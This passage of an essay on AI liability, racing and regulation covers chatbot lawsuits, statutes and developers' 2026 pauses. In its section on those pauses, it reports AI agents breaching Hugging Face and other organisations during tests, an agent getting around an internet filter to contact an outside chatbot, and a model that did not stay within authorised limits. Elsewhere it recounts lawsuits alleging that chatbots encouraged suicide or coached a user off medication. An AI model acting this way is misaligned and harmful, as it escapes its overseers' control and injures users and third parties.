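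Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once had a similar exception. If a rival was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because its model would then add little to the risk. It would also press the US government to regulate. The argument for lowering safeguards is close to the cancellation effect in Tan's model, where a developer disregards a catastrophe that its rival could cause anyway.

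Anthropic had also pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A developer with a large enough lead can pause without losing its position. It can test for three months and still release first if it is six months ahead, but not if it is one month ahead. Anthropic has therefore kept open the possibility of pausing mainly for situations where the first-mover incentive is weak. It has not promised to pause when the race is close, which is when a pause would set it back most.

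These policies show that companies expect competition to affect their safeguards, but they are not evidence that OpenAI has used its exception or that Anthropic would have kept its old pledge under competitive pressure.

News reports offer more direct evidence, though much of it comes from unnamed insiders. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed testing its new model GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week. A spokeswoman replied that the company had not cut corners, though the launch had been stressful for staff. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers who once had months to test a new OpenAI model now had days. OpenAI said that automation had made its testing more efficient. That could be true, but outsiders can't check it without knowing what the shorter tests left out.

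### Lawsuits since 2024

The table gives the main dates in the lawsuits over harm from chatbots.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, dies in Florida |
| October 2024 | His mother sues Character Technologies and Google |
| May 2025 | A federal judge lets most of her claims proceed |
| August 2025 | The parents of Adam Raine, aged 16, sue OpenAI |
| November 2025 | Seven more suits against OpenAI in California |
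| January 2026 | Character Technologies and Google agree to settle with Setzer's mother and other families |
| February 2026 | A California judge coordinates 12 cases against OpenAI |
| April 2026 | Families of seven victims of a Canadian school shooting sue OpenAI |
| June 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI |
| September 2026 | Thirty more complaints over the Canadian shooting |
| October 2026 | Eight more states sue OpenAI |
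| December 2026 | The California families are still waiting for a result |

Setzer killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued for product liability, negligence and deceptive trade practices, among other claims (*In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*, 2025). The judge accepted that the app could be a product. According to *AI Product Liability* (2026), a briefing by the law firm K&L Gates, the ruling also allowed claims against a company that had supplied the technology behind the app. If other courts follow the ruling, a large developer could be liable for what a small company builds on its model.

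Character Technologies also argued that free speech law protected its chatbot's output. The judge was not prepared to treat the output as protected speech at that stage, but she was deciding only whether Garcia had described a valid claim, not whether the claim was true. The case settled before trial, and AI Productivity points out that a settlement sets no precedent.

### The allegation that OpenAI rushed a launch

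The Raines' complaint makes one of the most direct claims of racing in these cases. It alleges that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, learned that Google would present a new model on 14 May 2024 and brought the launch of GPT-4o forward to 13 May. According to the complaint, this cut months of planned safety testing to a week. No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true.

In its answer, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had not caused Adam's death and had directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). It also blamed misuse, because its terms forbid users to ask for advice about suicide (Thubron, *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*). Both arguments are about who caused the death. OpenAI had denied in 2024 that it cut corners on the launch.

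Even if the Raines prove that OpenAI hurried, they may not win on that ground. A negligence claim also requires them to show that more testing would have revealed the fault that harmed Adam and led OpenAI to correct it. The tests that the Washington Post described looked for catastrophic risks, such as help with making weapons, so more time for them might not have helped a suicidal teenager.

The Raines also claim strict product liability, which doesn't depend on how long OpenAI spent testing. To prove a design defect, they would need to show that a safer design was possible. They point out that OpenAI already had technology to stop users from obtaining copyrighted material but did not use it to cut off conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

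Another family has since made a similar argument. Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after GPT-4o allegedly gave her a 25-day plan for stopping her medication. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that her parents rely on OpenAI's published rules for its models. Under those rules, users could not override the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text, but guidance against regulated medical advice carried less weight. OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and said it had since discontinued the model.

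If the families can use this kind of evidence to show that OpenAI knew how to stop the model from writing what it did, they don't need to explain why the model wrote it. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) points out the problem with having to explain this, which is that nobody can trace a particular answer to a particular line of a model's programming.

### Why the first case against OpenAI had to wait

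In November 2025, lawyers for seven other plaintiffs asked a California judge to combine their cases with the Raines'. Five of the eight cases concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In four of them, the plaintiffs argued that OpenAI had broken California's criminal law against encouraging suicide. If a court agreed, the breach would help them prove negligence.

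OpenAI supported the request, while the Raines opposed it. The judge granted it on 3 February 2026, after four more cases had joined. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) paused all 12 cases until a new judge took over the group, known as JCCP 5431. During the pause, nobody could ask the court to order the release of documents or rule on whether the complaints were valid.

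The petitioners argued that coordinating the cases would avoid contradictory rulings, and other developers could learn more from one judge's decisions on 12 cases than from the decisions of 12 judges. But coordination delayed the case of the Raines, who had sued first. The public would have learned most about racing from their allegation about testing. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) found that families were still waiting on 1 December to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

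Whether ChatGPT is a product remains unresolved. OpenAI has described it in these cases as a software-based service, National Law Review reports. If the court agreed, the strict liability claims could fail, but negligence claims would survive. The same article predicts that the documents plaintiffs obtain, including internal safety tests and records of known risks, will matter most, and it advises companies to document thorough testing. Van der Merwe and colleagues worried that fear of lawsuits would discourage them from doing so.

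### Harm to people who were not using the chatbot

Lawsuits by third parties bear more directly on whether liability corrects an externality than lawsuits by customers do. Several are now in court. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate alleges in a state suit that ChatGPT convinced him she was spying on him. His estate filed a separate federal suit, and in April 2026 a judge allowed it to proceed alongside the state case, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge reasoned that a design might have caused one death but not the other.

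The largest group of strangers to sue comes from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where a mass shooting took place in February 2026. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports that the families of seven victims sued in April because OpenAI had not alerted the police to the alleged shooter. Thirty more people who were present, including students and teachers, sued in September. These plaintiffs have to persuade a court that OpenAI had a duty to warn the authorities, and they also have to prove causation, as plaintiffs usually do.

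Private damages for such harms could be small compared with a leading developer's resources. Suppose each of the 12 coordinated cases ended with $6 million in damages, the amount the Los Angeles jury awarded in the social media trial. The total of $72 million would be about a quarter of 1 per cent of the $30 billion that OpenAI was seeking from investors. A dozen such cases would hardly affect a release date, though avoiding thousands of them might justify spending a lot on safeguards.

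On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI, with the same lawyers and long identical passages. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse the company of deceiving parents and others by telling them its products were safe when they weren't. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

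The complaints also accuse OpenAI of rushing from one release to the next with too little safety testing. Under a deception claim, the states have to show that the company's statements about safety were false or misleading. They may not have to prove that a particular test would have saved a particular person. That makes it easier to challenge racing in court, but a developer could respond by promising less, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge.

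### Statutes and bills

Legislatures have been busy over the same period. The table covers laws that bear on safety or liability.

| Law | Proposed | Adopted | Main duties begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021, with rules for these models added later | 2024 | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | April 2021 | 2024 | December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU revised Product Liability Directive | September 2022 | October 2024 | 9 December 2026 |
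| EU AI Liability Directive | September 2022 | Withdrawn in 2025 | None |
| California SB 53, frontier models | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 |
| California SB 243, companion chatbots | January 2025 | October 2025 | January 2026 |
| Illinois ban on AI therapy | Early 2025 | August 2025 | August 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act, frontier models | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 |

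The EU AI Act covers particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and the general-purpose models behind them. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The duties for high-risk uses were due to begin in August 2026 and August 2027, but the EU postponed them by 16 and 12 months respectively, partly because the technical standards were not ready. It did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models.

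The revised Product Liability Directive settles by statute the question that OpenAI is contesting in California. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. If a case is too technical for a victim to prove easily, a court may presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. The directive applies only to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Europe therefore took about 50 months to go from proposal to working rule, but the rule will cover every member state.

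The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have let courts hearing fault-based claims presume in some cases that a defendant's carelessness had caused an AI system's output. Without it, victims whose claims fall outside product liability still depend on each country's rules of proof.

California's SB 53 comes closest to a law on racing. Large developers of frontier models must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They don't need permission to release a model. They can also largely choose their own tests, which is the same weakness as in the federal petrol rules that Auffhammer and Kellogg studied. New York's RAISE Act has similar aims.

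The fines in these laws differ enormously. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. In the earlier example, a fine had to be at least $260 million to deter a developer from secretly skipping a $40 million test. The EU can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, which is almost $2 billion for a company with $65 billion in revenue. That would be enough in the example, provided the EU was willing to impose it.

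California's SB 243 uses liability to enforce safety rules. Operators of companion chatbots must have a procedure for users who talk about suicide, and must remind users to take breaks if they know those users are children. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. Another California law, AB 316, bars defendants from arguing that they are not responsible because an AI system acted on its own.

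### Proposals to extend or limit liability

In Congress, the AI LEAD Act of 2025 would treat AI systems as products nationwide and create a federal right to sue over defects. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties have also pushed for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. They argue that liability would give companies more reason to prevent cyberattacks by AI agents.

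Other proposals would reduce liability. The RISE Act of 2025 would give developers some protection from lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their models, provided the developers disclose how the models work. In Illinois, a 2026 bill, SB 3444, would shield frontier developers from liability for disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do $1 billion of damage, as long as the developers have published safety reports and have not acted intentionally or recklessly. WIRED reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported the bill.

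OpenAI's support for the bill suggests that it takes liability for disasters seriously, even if the most it could pay is far less than the harm. A company has little reason to seek protection from a liability it never expects to face. The bill would also create a compliance defence in the cases where a court applying negligence law might otherwise have considered whether the developer should have done more than publish a report.

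The state laws in the table could disappear before anyone can measure their effect. Congress has repeatedly considered preempting state AI laws. In May 2025, the House voted for a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many of them, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. By the spring of 2026, the department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, were challenging Colorado's AI law, according to Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026).

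### What companies changed

Lawsuits and statutes seem to have affected how carefully developers handle each release more than when they release systems or how many they deploy. The table lists some changes and what happened shortly before each one.

| Date | Change | Pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | OpenAI introduces parental controls | The Raines' suit, a federal inquiry into chatbots and children, and California's pending bill |
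| November 2025 | Character.AI stops under-18s from having open-ended chats | Garcia's suit and others, California's new law, and a Senate bill to ban companion chatbots for minors |
| January 2026 | xAI restricts Grok's editing of images of real people | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok, and the UK's regulator investigates |
| February 2026 | OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o from its consumer app | Twelve coordinated lawsuits, and low use of the model |
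| February 2026 | OpenAI says it will alert police more readily | Anger in Canada after the Tumbler Ridge shooting |

OpenAI's changes after the Raines sued it are the easiest to link to a lawsuit. On the day they sued, it published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, including its blocking of harmful content and users' access to emergency services. It later stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-18s. But Thubron reports that OpenAI relaxed some of its restrictions on mental health a month later. A company can reverse a voluntary change as soon as the pressure weakens or its customers complain.

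Character.AI's decision is harder to explain. It announced the limit on minors on 29 October 2025, five months after the ruling in Garcia's case, 16 days after California's governor signed SB 243, and one day after senators introduced their bill. The decision went further than California required, so SB 243 can't fully explain it. Fear of damages may have mattered more to Character.AI than it would to OpenAI, because Character.AI was much smaller and most of the suits concerned its only important product.

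In the last two rows, companies acted before any court had ruled. OpenAI said that few people still used GPT-4o when it withdrew the model, so it may have lost little business even if the lawsuits prompted the withdrawal. Within weeks of the shooting, it promised to contact the police sooner in future cases. The families sued later, in April, over its failure to do so in theirs.

The Grok case shows how quickly regulators can act. After users began making sexual images of real women and children with Grok, two governments blocked it within weeks, and xAI announced restrictions in January. Women also sued in California, where a federal judge later refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. An engineering professor told KQED that competitors would take notice if the women won and forced xAI to change. This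 is plausible because a ruling on one company's design would show other developers what courts expect.

Italy's data protection authority acted even earlier. At the end of March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy and restored it four weeks later with new privacy information and an age check. The authority could act so quickly because it already had the power to enforce a general privacy law.

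Privacy law has also delayed a release. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the United States in March 2023, but not in the EU until July, after Ireland's privacy regulator asked for more information. The delay did not slow Google's development of the model, and the company could keep winning customers elsewhere. A regulator with power over one market can protect people there without slowing an international race much.

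Most of the changes in the table are features or restrictions, such as parental controls. They may prevent deaths, which is reason enough to want them, but a company can add them without holding back its next model.

### The pauses of 2026

Developers did slow down in the summer and autumn of 2026. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. According to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. The paused training was meant to prepare models for release and used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August.

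Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. A month later, it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

OpenAI paused again after one of its agents got around an internet filter during training on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. By 25 September OpenAI had said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models with tools, as well as the use of those models with tools. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI had also shelved a model release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

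Liability may have contributed to these pauses. OpenAI was already defending many other lawsuits, and it could have faced a claim from Hugging Face, an identifiable victim that knew who had attacked it. But the pauses also coincided with bad publicity, investigations and proposals for new laws. The timing helps to separate some of these possible causes.

| Possible cause | When it began | How well the timing fits |
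|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits over suicides | August 2025 | Nearly a year of lawsuits before the first of these pauses |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | In force for about seven months before them |
| The companies' own incidents | July and September 2026 | Pauses followed within days or weeks |
| Possible claims by hacking victims | July 2026 | The same as for the incidents |
| Senate investigation of the Hugging Face attack | September 2026 | Too late for the August pause |
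| Suits by eight states | October 2026 | After the pauses |

The incidents fit best as an explanation for OpenAI's pause in September. OpenAI acted within five days, and a company whose agents get past its own controls has an immediate reason to stop, whatever the law, because the agents could damage its systems or leak its secrets. News agencies disagree, though, about what triggered the pause. The Press Trust of India connected it with the incident on 20 September, while the Associated Press connected it with agents that had probed US government websites during the summer.

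Liability for hacking began at the same time as the incidents, so dates can't separate their effects. To measure the effect of liability, we would need a developer that had a similar incident but could not be sued, and there isn't one. SB 53 and the older lawsuits did not cause a pause by themselves, but they may have made the companies more worried about what would follow a second incident, which the table would not show. Internal emails might settle the question if a court ever orders the companies to produce them.

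OpenAI delayed alone, which neither company would do in the two-company example at the start. Perhaps it had little to lose from a two-week delay, or it thought the danger to itself was high. The second explanation fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which firms slow down by themselves when racing is dangerous enough to them. OpenAI did not stop everything. According to a caption in Bernard and Hendrix, it was rolling out Dots, a new system of autonomous agents, on 1 October.

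Its rivals went ahead with new models. Anthropic released one on 22 September, and Google announced one with restricted access on 30 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for independent evaluators inside each company, coordination across the industry and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. As the theory of racing predicts, neither company committed to slowing down alone.

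On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also accepted outside audits by signing the White House accord that Gan criticised. No court can enforce the voluntary accord, but it can still create some liability, because a state might sue for deception if a company published a false statement about an audit.

### How long the law took

Courts received complaints quickly and resolved them slowly. The next table counts months from the event in the first column.

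| Starting point | Legal response | Months |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's launch, November 2022 | Italy's order | 4 |
| ChatGPT's launch, November 2022 | EU duties on general-purpose models begin | 32 |
| Setzer's death, February 2024 | His mother sues | 8 |
| Setzer's death, February 2024 | Judge lets most claims proceed | 15 |
| Setzer's death, February 2024 | California's SB 243 takes effect | 22 |
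| Setzer's death, February 2024 | Settlement | 22 |
| Raine's death, April 2025 | His parents sue | 4 |

Setzer's mother sued a year before California passed SB 243, its law on companion chatbots. The law took effect in the same month that she and the companies agreed to settle. It applied to every company that offered such a chatbot in California, while the settlement bound only the companies she had sued. At the end of 2026, OpenAI was subject to the law but had not yet faced a verdict, since the families in the other coordinated cases were still waiting.

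Litigation can speed up regulation even when the case produces no precedent. Garcia's lawsuit had made her son's death widely known, and she campaigned for SB 243. Without the lawsuit, the bill might have passed later or not at all, so its passage should not be treated as a narrow win for the legislature over the courts.

Europe's timetable looks worse counted from the first proposal, since the high-risk duties will begin more than six and a half years later. But legislators added rules for general-purpose models while the bill was under discussion, and those rules took effect less than three years after ChatGPT appeared. OpenAI and its rivals released several generations of models in that time, so neither courts nor legislators kept pace with them.

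### Which harms have reached a court

Most of the harms now in court happened to identifiable people. Families blame chatbots for suicides, a murder and a failure to report a future killer. Women have sued over sexual images, and parents over their children's data. These plaintiffs often have a record of the chatbot conversations. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* describes a suit filed in October 2026 in which a man alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him, though prosecutors had dropped the criminal case against her for lack of evidence.

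Nobody has brought a comparable claim over an AI catastrophe, because none has happened. A court may also not want to discuss the possibility of one. Musk's suit against OpenAI was about whether its leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose, and he lost in May 2026 because he had waited too long to sue. WSOC-TV's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* reports that the judge made it clear she did not want the trial to become a debate about AI's dangers.

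SB 53 and the EU's rules on general-purpose models already apply to AI risks before anyone is hurt, which is an advantage of regulation. We don't yet know whether these laws have led developers to test their models better.

The attack on Hugging Face resembles the warning accidents in Weil's proposal, because it did limited damage but may have revealed a much larger danger. But constitutional limits on punitive damages would probably keep any award far below the cost of that danger. A lawsuit over a chatbot user's suicide would give developers even less reason to reduce it, because a developer can make a chatbot respond better to distress without making its agents any easier to control.

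Iowa's lawsuit may bring a court closer to the larger risks, because it includes a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. All eight states also cite the company's admissions about Hugging Face. A state suing under a consumer protection law usually doesn't have to show that the product injured a resident, so a judge could examine OpenAI's testing without waiting for an agent to do serious harm in Iowa.
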